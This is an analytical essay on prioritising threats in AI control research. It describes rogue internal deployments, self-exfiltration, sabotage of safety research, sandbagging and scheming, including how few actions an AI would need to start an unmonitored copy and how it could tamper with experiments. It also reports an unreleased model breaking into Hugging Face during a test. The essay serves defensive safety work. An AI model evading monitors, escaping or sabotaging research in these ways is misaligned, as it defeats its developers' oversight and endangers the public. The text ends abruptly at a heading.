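# Which threats from untrusted AI should AI control research address first?

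## AI control and the threats it is meant to stop

AI control is a branch of AI safety research concerned with measures that would prevent a catastrophe even if an AI system were misaligned and trying to defeat them. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, gave the field its name and much of its early shape. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, they compared the task with corporate security. A firm can never be certain that all its employees are loyal, so its security staff plan as if some are not and limit the damage any of them could do. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted AI companies to treat their own powerful models the same way.

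For some time, control existed mostly in papers and blog posts. In April 2026, Redwood and the research organisation FAR.AI held the field's second annual conference. According to FAR.AI's account, *ControlConf 2026* (2026), 200 people attended, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described controls already running inside their companies.

### Control and alignment

Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose developers want working software, but their coding agent aims only to pass the tests. When it cannot pass a test honestly, it rewrites the test. Alignment researchers try to find out whether a model has such aims and how to train it not to have them. Control researchers ask what the model could do if it were hostile, and whether the safety measures around it would still work, without trying to settle whether it has such aims.

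The misaligned model that most worries them is one that schemes. Scheming is behaving well in training and tests in order to gain power later, as when a model gives its examiners the answers they hope for and waits until somebody grants it wider permissions. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* splits the risk from such models into two factors:

chance of catastrophe through scheming = chance that the model schemes × chance of catastrophe if it does

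Alignment work lowers the chance that the model schemes, and control work lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does, so scheming leads to catastrophe only if both fail. For example, if a model has a one-in-five chance of scheming, and a scheming model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is one in fifty, and halving either chance halves that risk.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted more work on control partly because developers can test it more easily than alignment. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of alignment, because a schemer would behave well too. This problem has grown since they wrote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Control tests instead measure what a model is able to do. The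 developer first decides which models are untrusted, meaning capable enough to cause serious harm while nobody can confirm their good intentions. The only way Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that a model was too weak for it, and they put GPT-4 in that class. A model therefore becomes untrusted by becoming more capable. A coding agent good enough to rewrite its developer's security software would qualify, even if nobody had seen it do anything wrong.

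A red team, people playing the attacker, then looks for the most damaging strategy the untrusted model could follow. If a team at least as good at this as the model finds nothing that works, the model probably would not either. Catching the model in the act counts as success. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that a company is far more likely to shut its model down until there is a credible remedy once it has plain proof that the model is working against it.

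The method has limits, which its inventors acknowledged. One is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, on a test or on real work. For example, a model that can find security holes might report none when its examiners ask. Sandbagging undermines control because the argument that a model is safely contained depends on knowing what it can do. Partly for this reason, Greenblatt and Shlegeris advised against taking evaluation results at face value. Where an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, they thought the true figure was more like 5% to 20%. They also did not expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful AI, since at some point the people and weaker models doing the checking fall too far behind. Their target was early transformative AI, which can do much of the work of AI research but is not far beyond human ability. The hope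 is that such systems, safely contained, could do the research that makes their successors trustworthy.

A model can also be untrustworthy without scheming. Some models may be fitness-seeking, meaning they are motivated to do whatever scores well in training and evaluation or gets them deployed, without a long-term plan. People can also corrupt a model on purpose. CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes how an attacker could tamper with training data so that a model behaves dangerously under chosen conditions. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* therefore widens the definition of control to cover safety under any pessimistic assumption about how a model will behave once in use.

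### Agents inside AI companies

Most of the literature on control is about AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, running code and using other software. A customer's agent usually has access to the customer's files, while an agent used inside the company that built it may have access to that company's code, computing clusters, and model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it.

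Agents already do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code entering the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Automated Claude reviewers check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged, so Claude now reviews much of the code it writes. Agents can also have broad permissions. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little instruction, and in about two hours it found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix.

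Agents also run experiments, including some in safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question that matters for overseeing later models. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

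The share of research that AI directs is smaller, though no longer trivial. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in September 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. AI's abilities remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

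Outsiders can verify only part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before, largely with AI's help. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The exact speed is open to doubt, but what matters for control is that these agents write the code that restrains them and help to train and test the next models.

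### Sorting the threats

In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Shlegeris proposed an early way to sort what could go wrong in this setting. A rogue deployment consists of AI agents running without their developer's knowledge or permission. An internal rogue deployment runs on the developer's own computers, for instance when a copy of a model runs on the company's chips outside the monitoring system. An external one runs on somebody else's computers. Self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights out of the developer's machines, would make an external rogue deployment possible.

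Shlegeris divided catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. In those that do, the safety measures work at first, but a failure lets a copy of the model run outside them, and that copy then causes the catastrophe. In the rest, the measures all stay in place but prove inadequate. For example, a fully monitored AI that helps prepare intelligence analyses might insert errors too slight for anyone to notice until the accumulated advice led a government into a foolish war.

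Shlegeris used "catastrophe" to mean only the final, unacceptable result, such as an AI amassing great power or starting a war. He did not count escape from a datacentre, though it might make such a result likely. A developer therefore has to show both that the AI cannot directly cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are on and that no rogue deployment can begin while they are on. Companies tend to leave the second task to their security departments. Shlegeris thought this was a mistake, because a scheming model working as a programmer would quite likely make a rogue deployment part of its plan, and safety researchers would then be neglecting its main line of attack.

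Greenblatt's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (Redwood Research, March 2025) widened the scheme by treating rogue deployments as one case of a larger kind of failure. It sorts the threats from misaligned AI into three clusters.

Rogue deployments belong to a cluster of threats that violate security invariants. A security invariant is a well-defined property that a company wants to hold at all times, such as "every internal AI agent is monitored" or "our models never run outside our own servers". An agent might break one by running an unmonitored copy of itself, gaining permissions that nobody gave it, or carrying out a large training run without declaring it. Not all of these require hacking in the usual sense, but they do require privileged access, so they arise mainly when a company uses AI internally and rarely with an ordinary customer's chatbot.

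An agent can also do harm while obeying every such rule, by sabotaging work that bears on AI risk. Sabotage means deliberately spoiling the work or steering its result towards a harmful end. An agent assigned to alignment research might hold back its best ideas or introduce a subtle error so that the research fails. An agent helping to train the next model might plant a hidden loyalty in that model. Greenblatt's list of potential targets for sabotage extends beyond AI companies to biological defence and weapons systems.

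The remaining cluster is harm through side effects, where an AI may do its assigned work properly but cause damage in some other way. For example, an agent might talk a company's employees out of their safety concerns while helping them with their code. Agents deployed to the public might hack outside organisations, or earn money and spend it on dangerous projects.

These clusters differ in how many bad actions a disaster would take. Violations of security invariants are mostly concentrated failures, catastrophes that a few actions can cause. Sabotage and side effects tend to be diffuse failures, harms that build up over many actions, no one of which is decisive. Greenblatt allowed for exceptions, such as a single piece of work so important that spoiling it would be enough. The difference affects how a company can respond. A reviewer who reads an agent's work a day late may still catch a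 slow campaign of bad research, but will be too late to stop a break-in that took ten minutes. However, a harm that takes only a few actions may not become irreversible quickly. A comment on the post gives the example of a batch of training data that would make the next model misaligned, which might take only a few actions to produce but leave the developer plenty of time to find it before training begins.

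Greenblatt called the boundaries fuzzy. Stealing a company's research secrets, for example, could fall under any of the three headings depending on how it happens. One threat can also lead to another. Suppose agents assigned to strengthen a company's internal security sabotage the work by leaving a weakness that does no immediate damage. Later an agent uses the weakness to run copies of itself unmonitored, and those copies tamper with the experiments meant to show whether the next model is safe. The company then trusts a model it should not. Each step would have been easier if an agent had persuaded the staff to relax their checks. Guarding against one threat can therefore reduce several others, and neglecting it can undo work against them.

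Other groupings overlap heavily with Greenblatt's. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) gives Google DeepMind's categories as loss of control, work sabotage and direct harm. Google DeepMind counts theft of a model's weights as direct harm, while Greenblatt puts it under broken security invariants. Anthropic's risk reports work through eight specific pathways by which an AI's actions could set up a later catastrophe. Greenblatt then ranked the threats, and others have disputed both the ranking and the assumption that schemers are the models to plan for. Priorities matter because the same limited supply of researchers, computing power and goodwill from company leaders has to cover the whole field.

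## How likelihood, severity and tractability combine into a ranking

A ranking of threats depends on how likely each one is, how much damage it would do, and how much the risk would fall with more work. It helps to estimate these separately, because people who agree that a threat is serious can still disagree about whether to work on it first.

Likelihood combines p, the chance that a model attempts the harm, with q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The first depends on the model's motives, and the second depends on its abilities and the defences around it. An agent that keeps trying to copy its weights out of the company but never gets past the network has a high p and a low q, whereas one that has an administrator's password but never misuses it has a low p and a high q.

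Severity, S, is the size of the loss if the attempt succeeds. Any unit will do, as long as it is the same for every threat. Severity is hard to judge because it depends on what happens afterwards. For example, preventing a disaster caused by early transformative AI does less good if a successor model later causes one anyway.

Tractability, r, is the share of the remaining risk that one more unit of effort would remove. A unit might be a year of a researcher's time or a given amount of computing power. Two quantities follow:

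expected loss = p × q × S

value of one more unit of effort = p × q × S × r

The value of effort is a better guide than expected loss to what the next researcher should work on, because it measures how much good the next piece of work would do, rather than how much the threat matters.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, chosen only to show the arithmetic. A severity of 1 stands for one serious attack on an outside organisation.

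| Threat | p | q | S | r | Expected loss | Value of one more unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue internal deployment | 0.05 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Sabotaged safety research | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Attacks on outsiders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Rogue internal deployment has the largest expected loss, but it is the least valuable place to put the next unit of effort, which would remove only a tenth of the risk. Sabotaged research comes first. Attacks on outsiders move up to second place because the first unit of effort would remove half of the risk, although their expected loss is only a quarter of that from rogue deployment.

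The ranking changes as the work proceeds. Suppose each unit of work on a threat removes the same share of that threat's remaining risk. The first two units should go to sabotaged research, where they are worth 0.18 and 0.144. A third would be worth only 0.115 there, so it should go to attacks on outsiders. The fourth should go to sabotaged research and the fifth to rogue internal deployment. A developer with five units would therefore work on all three threats.

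Small errors in the estimates can also change the order. If p for rogue internal deployment were 0.09 instead of 0.05, the threat would rank equal with sabotaged research, and nobody can yet measure a model's motives precisely enough to distinguish those two figures. Estimates of ability can be wrong too. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing costs, and r has to reflect such costs.

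Some specialists doubt that probabilities belong in the ranking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites work arguing that the usual probabilistic methods do not fit loss of control. Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that break, but an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to disaster through its interactions with people and other systems. The paper favors a safety engineering technique in which analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, list the states of the system that could lead to them, and then map who or what controls each part. This is a good way to find threats that nobody had thought of, but it does not rank them, and a manager with one researcher to assign has to compare threats somehow. Using invented figures at least makes the manager's comparison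 explicit.

### Assuming that every model will attack

Control researchers mostly don't estimate p. They assume the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, which sets p to 1 in the formula, and study only what the model could achieve.

If we assume that the model will certainly attempt the attack (p = 1), the expected loss is q × S, where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds and S is the severity. This is an upper bound, because any smaller p would lower the expected loss. A company that can show that at most one attempt in a thousand would succeed has therefore capped the risk without having to know its model's motives. The cap still holds if the next model has worse motives, provided that it is no more capable.

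Worst-case thinking also suits an opponent that chooses how to attack. If a company blocks one line of attack, a scheming model can switch to another, so p for each threat depends partly on the defences against the others. Past behaviour would then be a poor guide to future attempts, and it makes sense to look for the weakest point in the defences.

However, the assumption distorts the ranking of threats. Setting p to 1 throughout the invented example makes the next unit of effort worth 2.0 for rogue internal deployment, 1.8 for sabotaged research and 0.25 for attacks on outsiders. Rogue deployment moves from last place to first, although its success rate, severity and tractability are unchanged. The assumption multiplies the value of work on rogue deployment by 20, but the value of work on outside attacks by only 2. In general, the less likely a model is to attempt a harm, the more the assumption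 overstates the value of working on it.

Setting p to 1 for every threat assumes that models' motives do not favour any one threat. If models were equally likely to attempt every harm, this would not change the order, since a factor common to all the threats does not affect their ranking. But there is little reason to expect that. A fitness-seeking model might cheat on a test today and have no use for a secret copy of itself, while a schemer might avoid cheating because it could expose its scheming. Even the weakest point in a company's defences is a likely target only if it leads to something the model wants. To improve the ranking, researchers do not need exact probabilities, and it would be enough to know, say, that a model is about ten times as likely to attempt one harm as another.

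Some evidence suggests that such estimates are possible. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 29 sets of tasks to score 13 AI models on misaligned motives, ability to do harm, and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that loss of control requires all three at once. Motive corresponds roughly to p, and the other two scores to q. The researchers then tested the models in 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when a model completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing.

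The combined scores tracked the models' average failure rates closely, with a correlation of 0.84. Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2, although the two were about equally capable. The researchers attributed this to differences in evading the monitor. This is evidence against ranking by raw capability, but not against setting p to 1, because evasion is part of q. Their tests of Alibaba's Qwen models are more directly relevant to motive. Versions that reasoned before answering were more capable and scored higher on misaligned motives than versions that did not.

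When Huang and colleagues looked at individual scenarios as well as whole models, the correlation fell to 0.57, which would account for about a third of the variation. This weaker result is the most relevant one for ranking threats. It may also overstate how well the method works, since they built each scenario by combining the same ingredients that they had scored. Their approach is better at showing which models are dangerous than which harm a given model will attempt.

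### What the formula leaves out

Two threats that cause equal immediate damage can differ in whether that damage can be undone. A company can rerun a sabotaged experiment, but it can't take back model weights that have been copied to someone else's computers. The severity term S can account for this difference if it includes all later losses, but whoever sets it must then guess how long the harm would last.

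Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, measured reversibility separately from severity. They took 12 scenarios of lost control from the literature and plotted each by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt once it has begun). The mildest group, "deviation", covers harms that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both scales, so the two are less independent than they look on the graph. They also declined to estimate how likely any scenario was. Their work can therefore help a government decide which outcomes to fear most, but it cannot determine which threat an additional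 researcher should work on.

The formula accounts for neglectedness, or how little other people are already doing, only if r describes the next unit of effort on top of the work that will happen anyway. For example, Greenblatt put hacking and terrorism by monitored AI agents at the bottom of his list and thought that preventing them might be very easy. If companies will do that work for ordinary commercial reasons, a safety researcher will have little risk left to remove. Otherwise, the ease of prevention is a reason to start with these threats, because a little work removes most of the risk.

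Some defences reduce several threats at once. Greenblatt expected the methods for getting honest work out of AI to overlap substantially from one task to another, and he thought defences built against sudden failures could often be adapted for slow ones. The value of such a defence is the sum of its benefits across threats. In the invented example, a project might remove only 6% of the risk from rogue internal deployment, 10% of the risk from sabotaged research and 20% of the risk from attacks on outsiders. Its value would be 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.05, or 0.2, which is more than a unit of effort would achieve against any one threat. Ranking threats one by one misses this combined value, so researchers may do better to rank projects.

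Work on one threat can also reduce the expected loss from another. Suppose that guarding against sabotage also protects the company's security work, and so lowers the chance that an attempted rogue internal deployment succeeds from 0.2 to 0.18. The expected loss from rogue deployment then falls from 1.0 to 0.9, which raises the value of the work on sabotage by 0.1, from 0.18 to 0.28. Work on rogue deployment also reduces the expected loss from sabotage, and anyone who counts only one of these effects will favour the threat they started from.

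### Concentrated and diffuse failures

Concentrated failures take a few actions and diffuse ones take many, and this difference affects both q and r. Suppose reviewers check a random one in every hundred actions and always recognise a bad one. They would miss a single disastrous action 99 times in 100, but they would miss every action in a campaign of 300 bad ones only about one time in 20. On this reasoning, a company can contain diffuse failures with fairly little review, but to contain concentrated ones it has to search for the few actions that matter.

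Greenblatt drew much the same conclusion. Where a few actions could do great harm, he wanted companies to hold back suspicious actions until someone had reviewed them, and to review them quickly so that important projects did not stall. In other cases, he would accept a slower review.

The arithmetic depends on reviewers recognising sabotage when they check it, which is hardest with diffuse failures. Each of 300 slightly worse choices of experiment looks like an ordinary mistake. If reviewers recognise only one in a hundred of the bad actions they check, the campaign escapes detection about 97% of the time. The large number of actions then does little to help reviewers catch the campaign, and detection depends on how easily anyone can judge the work.

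Greenblatt thought that companies could easily spot the rare tasks where a single act of sabotage could be disastrous, and could check those more closely. He found it harder to plan for violations of security invariants, because they could happen during fairly routine use. Some urgent work, such as fighting a war with AI-controlled robots, leaves no time for review, but he thought that such work might never arise and would be only a small part of AI use if it did.

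The reader who raised the case of poisoned training data was objecting to Greenblatt's call for immediate review, since a developer can still inspect the data before using it. The reader's other example is dangerously insecure code that seldom runs.

The objection is sound, and it shows that the number of actions a failure takes is separate from the time left to respond. Greenblatt grouped the two together by describing failures that take few actions "or" happen quickly. With weeks available for inspection, a poisoned training set may be more tractable than an equally severe break-in, so work on it may be more valuable. But the delay helps only if the developer inspects the data before training on it and the inspection can detect the poison.

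### How companies and regulators choose

AI companies and regulators have published rules for selecting risks, but these rules cover a wider range of dangers than untrusted AI. None of them uses the full formula.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fully tracks an AI ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. The abilities that meet all five criteria fall under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's capacity to improve itself.

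OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes every one of these tests. If estimates of severity and probability were multiplied instead, great severity could make up for a low probability. Tractability isn't one of the tests. Likelihood matters only in that a risk needs a plausible route to harm, so an unlikely risk with such a route passes just as a likely one does.

The threats that control researchers focus on tend to rank low under these rules. OpenAI placed sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which includes planting weaknesses in the code of safety systems, in a lower group that it studies but does not fully track. It explained that abilities in this group either need more research before they can be measured rigorously or do no direct harm but could weaken the defences against other risks. A threat that weakens the defences against every other threat should gain priority for that reason,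 and a threat that nobody can measure yet may be the one that most needs research. OpenAI's reasons are still understandable in a framework built around measurable thresholds.

The framework does recognise one such link. OpenAI notes that a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might get around monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to manage all its other risks. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that no other tracked category triggers such safeguards.

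OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, which Constantin reported dates mostly from December 2023. It was still using the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The choice of rule can decide whether a risk makes the list at all. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that although persuasion may well need a society-wide response, OpenAI should still track it. Companies that sign up to the European rules have to assess persuasion.

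Those rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks that are specific to highly capable models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely.

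The code lists further characteristics that companies should consider during this search, including several that the formula omits. They include whether a harm could outpace the response to it, set off other harms, or be hard or impossible to reverse, and whether a small number of actors or events could trigger it. The code gives these characteristics no weights, so they help companies decide whether to list a risk but don't determine its rank.

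After that, signatories estimate each risk's probability and severity, in numbers or in words, and decide whether it is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. According to CSET, a company must reduce and reassess any risk it finds too high until every risk is acceptable. This makes sense for a regulator, which does not want a company to excuse one danger by pointing to its progress on another, but it is less helpful to a research team that cannot work on everything at once. Most of the threats in Greenblatt's three clusters would fall under loss of control, and the code does not rank them.

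To meet these obligations and similar ones in California, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower bar than the one in the company's other framework. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of loss of control, although it calls most of its risk levels in that area exploratory. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold merely because it could not rule this out. Such caution resembles setting p to 1 and has the same weakness as a guide to priorities, because if a company cannot rule out several dangers, they all look equally urgent.

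Francesca Gomez, a former risk manager who founded the AI safety organisation Wiser Human, proposes a method closer to the formula in *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities* (2025). She builds scenarios by combining hazards, which are conditions or abilities that could lead to harm, with the harmful impacts that a company wants to avoid. In her example, an AI reviews software before its release and writes a recommendation for the decision-maker. The hazards are the AI's awareness of its own position, its persuasiveness and its access to the decision-maker. In the scenario, the AI manipulates the decision to expand its own power, and Gomez sets a tolerance of less than 1% for this happening.

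The next step is to break the scenario into everything that must go right for the AI, and to estimate the likelihood of each part from tests, experiments or expert opinion. Gomez gave no figures, so the ones here are invented to show how the method works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI realises its summary will determine the decision, a 40% chance that it then slants the summary, and a 50% chance that the slanted summary misleads the reader. The overall risk is 10%. Training readers to notice manipulation might lower the last figure to 40% and the overall risk to 8%, still far above the limit. A new safeguard would therefore have to stop more than seven in eight of the remaining cases. Gomez would also count how many harmless summaries the safeguard held up, since false alarms are one of its drawbacks.

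This gives researchers a definite target, which neither OpenAI's tests nor the EU code does. It also keeps the model's willingness to attack separate from its chance of success. Its weak point is that the parts can only be safely multiplied if each figure already takes account of the ones before it. An AI shrewd enough to realise that its summary matters is probably also better than average at slanting one without detection, and estimates that ignore this will make the scenario look less likely than it is.

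Tolerances also have to reflect severity. In the earlier example, the chance of a successful rogue internal deployment was 1%, against 3% for sabotaged research and 25% for attacks on outsiders. If a company set the same 1% limit for each, attacks on outsiders would look by far the most urgent and rogue deployment would look almost acceptable, even though rogue deployment carries the largest expected loss. Gomez avoids this by setting each tolerance according to the kind of impact. Where several threats exceed their limits, her method shows how far each risk has to fall, but the company still needs an estimate of r to decide which to tackle first.

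## The case for putting rogue internal deployments first

When Ryan Greenblatt ranked the threats for Redwood Research in March 2025, he did not multiply estimates of likelihood, severity and tractability. He wrote an ordered list and defended it in words, mostly by describing how bad each failure could become. His priorities, from first to last, were:

1. Preventing or catching rogue internal deployments, where the AI runs completely unmonitored.
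2. Getting useful work out of possibly misaligned AIs without sabotage, beginning with safety research that people can easily check.
3. Preventing or catching other security failures, including self-exfiltration.
4. Preventing substantial manipulation and persuasion.
5. Making it harder for AIs to sandbag on tests of their abilities, or to manipulate the experiments that people run on them.
6. Getting useful work without sabotage on tasks that people find hard to check, such as conceptual research and strategic advice.
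7. Preventing very large harms to outsiders, such as terrorism and hacking, by AIs that are not part of a rogue deployment.

Greenblatt called the order rough, and it assumes a developer that would pause for about six months for the sake of safety. Because he was ranking goals for researchers, the list includes getting good work out of an AI as well as stopping attacks. His ranking therefore puts rogue internal deployments ahead of even the safety research a company relies on to make its later models trustworthy.

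### How severe the worst case could be

The argument for addressing rogue internal deployments first starts from an extreme case, in which the deployment uses a large share of the company's computing power and can alter any code running in the datacentre, including experiments and the training of the next model. In Greenblatt's example, an AI uses 25% of the company's computing power and tampers freely with other jobs without being caught.

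The computing power would be dangerous even without the tampering. With nobody reading its reasoning, the AI could work out better plans for gaining power, develop biological or cyber weapons, and carry out its own AI research. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for defending itself against its own agents, also judges that computing power matters much more to an AI attacker than to a human one. An AI can become more capable by running more copies of itself on the chips it takes over, which a human intruder cannot do. A human can also prepare an attack at home, whereas an AI inside a company has to prepare on the company's machines, where it risks detection unless it has unmonitored chips.

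The power to tamper makes things worse, because employees learn what is happening in a datacentre mainly through software that runs there. Suppose a team trains a model in a new way and tests whether this made it more honest. An AI that can alter any job could change the training, the test or the reported score, and the team would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

A company that discovers a misaligned model would normally study it, develop a remedy and check that the remedy works. Greenblatt thought a full-strength rogue deployment could plausibly spoil all of the company's alignment research, and that it could even more easily interfere with safety techniques on machines the AI already controlled. Managers would still approve budgets and releases, but they would be relying on evidence that the AI could edit. Greenblatt concluded that the AI would in effect control the company's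 core operations, and that an undetected deployment of this kind would be nearly the worst problem possible.

If each step holds, a full-strength rogue deployment is at least as severe as sabotaged safety research, because it would let the AI sabotage all of that research. Sabotage may still deserve more effort, since it may be much more likely. The argument also depends on the deployment being large and having wide permissions. Greenblatt accepted that an AI might get only limited computing power, or might fail to extend its permissions. A hidden copy that runs on a few chips and can't alter other jobs could well do less harm than a year of skilfully sabotaged research.

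In his earlier post for Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris gave a separate reason to worry about rogue deployments, which is that a company may have few chances to catch an AI starting one. Unless an AI is far more capable than people, gaining enough wealth, weapons or influence to cause a catastrophe will require many suspicious actions, and a monitor could catch any of them. But an AI that already has access to its own weights and some chips might need only about twenty lines of simple code to start a rogue deployment. Once the rogue copy is running, the company can no longer see the actions that would have given it away.

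A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose monitoring catches one harmful action in a thousand, and a catastrophe requires 10,000 harmful actions. An AI that remains under monitoring has about one chance in 22,000 of finishing undetected. If it needs only 20 harmful actions to start an unmonitored copy, it has a 98% chance of doing so undetected, and the copy can then take the 10,000 actions needed for the catastrophe.

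The figures assume that every action is equally easy to catch. But a company would probably watch access to its weights more closely than ordinary coding, and if it caught one in ten of the actions needed to start a copy, the AI's chance of starting one would fall from 98% to 12%. The small number of actions therefore also helps defenders, who know roughly which ones to monitor.

Shlegeris acknowledged that his argument would be weaker if an AI could cause a catastrophe in a few actions without a rogue deployment. The most compelling example he had heard was an AI corrupting the training of its successor. If that is feasible, a company would have as few chances to stop this kind of sabotage as to stop a rogue deployment, so the number of chances would no longer be a reason to rank rogue deployments above it.

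### Why self-exfiltration ranks lower

Greenblatt placed self-exfiltration third, along with other security failures, because an escaped AI would probably have much less computing power than a rogue internal deployment. It would be beyond its developer's reach, but it would have to rent, earn or steal its chips while companies and governments with similar models and far more chips moved ahead of it. If an internal deployment secretly held 25,000 chips and an escaped copy rented 500, the copy would have a fiftieth of the computing power. It would also have no inside access, so it could not alter the company's experiments or the training of the next model.

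Shlegeris reached the same ranking mainly because he thought self-exfiltration would be easier to prevent. Model weights are large files, and a company can limit how much data leaves its datacentre, which might make attempts to copy them out very easy to detect. That limit would not expose a rogue internal deployment, which does not have to send the weights anywhere.

A rogue internal deployment is easier to stop than escaped copies, however. The company knows where its datacentre is and can shut all of it down or, in an emergency, destroy it. Shlegeris considered this reliable, though expensive. Escaped copies could be anywhere, and Phuong and colleagues noted that the developer would see little or nothing of what the copies were doing and could not shut them down. Stix and colleagues plotted the persistence of harms, meaning how hard they are to stop once they have begun, separately from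 their severity. Self-exfiltration probably ranks worse on persistence.

An off switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it and the AI is still confined to the company's own computers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which proposes precautions for companies that automate their AI research, lists escape among the things an AI might prepare during an unauthorised internal deployment. The AI could work on copying itself to outside machines while nobody was monitoring it. Preventing unauthorised internal deployments would therefore also prevent some external ones, though an AI that was deployed internally would still have to get past any limits on outgoing data.

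Greenblatt described several circumstances in which self-exfiltration could still be disastrous. For example, it could make a pause in AI development unworkable. A pause is meant to give people time to solve safety problems before anyone builds something more dangerous, but an escaped AI would not comply with it. The AI could spend the pause gathering money and chips, and the longer the pause lasted, the more pressure its developer would feel to resume work to keep up. This matters less if the developer was never going to pause for long.

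An escaped AI could also ally itself with a government that has plenty of chips but has failed to steal the model. The government would get the model, and the AI would get computing power. This seems the most serious exception, since Greenblatt ranks self-exfiltration lower mainly because an escaped AI would be short of computing power. The AI would still lack access to its old developer's systems, but that might not matter much if it had a government's resources.

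Even without an ally, an escaped AI with only a small number of chips might be lethal if attacking turns out to be much easier than defending, or if society spends too little on its defences.

Self-exfiltration adds less danger when the weights are already public or many groups have stolen them, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can already do so. Greenblatt also reasoned that if other rogue AIs were already exploiting every profitable opening, a newcomer could not earn enough to run many copies of itself. He still thought another escape would be bad, because people would probably prefer human control of a stolen model to an AI acting for itself. The internal threat would shrink much less if the weights were public, because an AI working inside the datacentre would still have access to the company's chips, experiments and next training run, which outsiders would lack.

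The comparison with self-exfiltration therefore depends on how long a rogue internal deployment could stay hidden. If the company found the deployment within a day, it could probably end the problem by shutting down machines, and exfiltrated weights would be the greater worry. Greenblatt's ranking makes more sense if the deployment could go unnoticed for months.

### Whether anyone would notice

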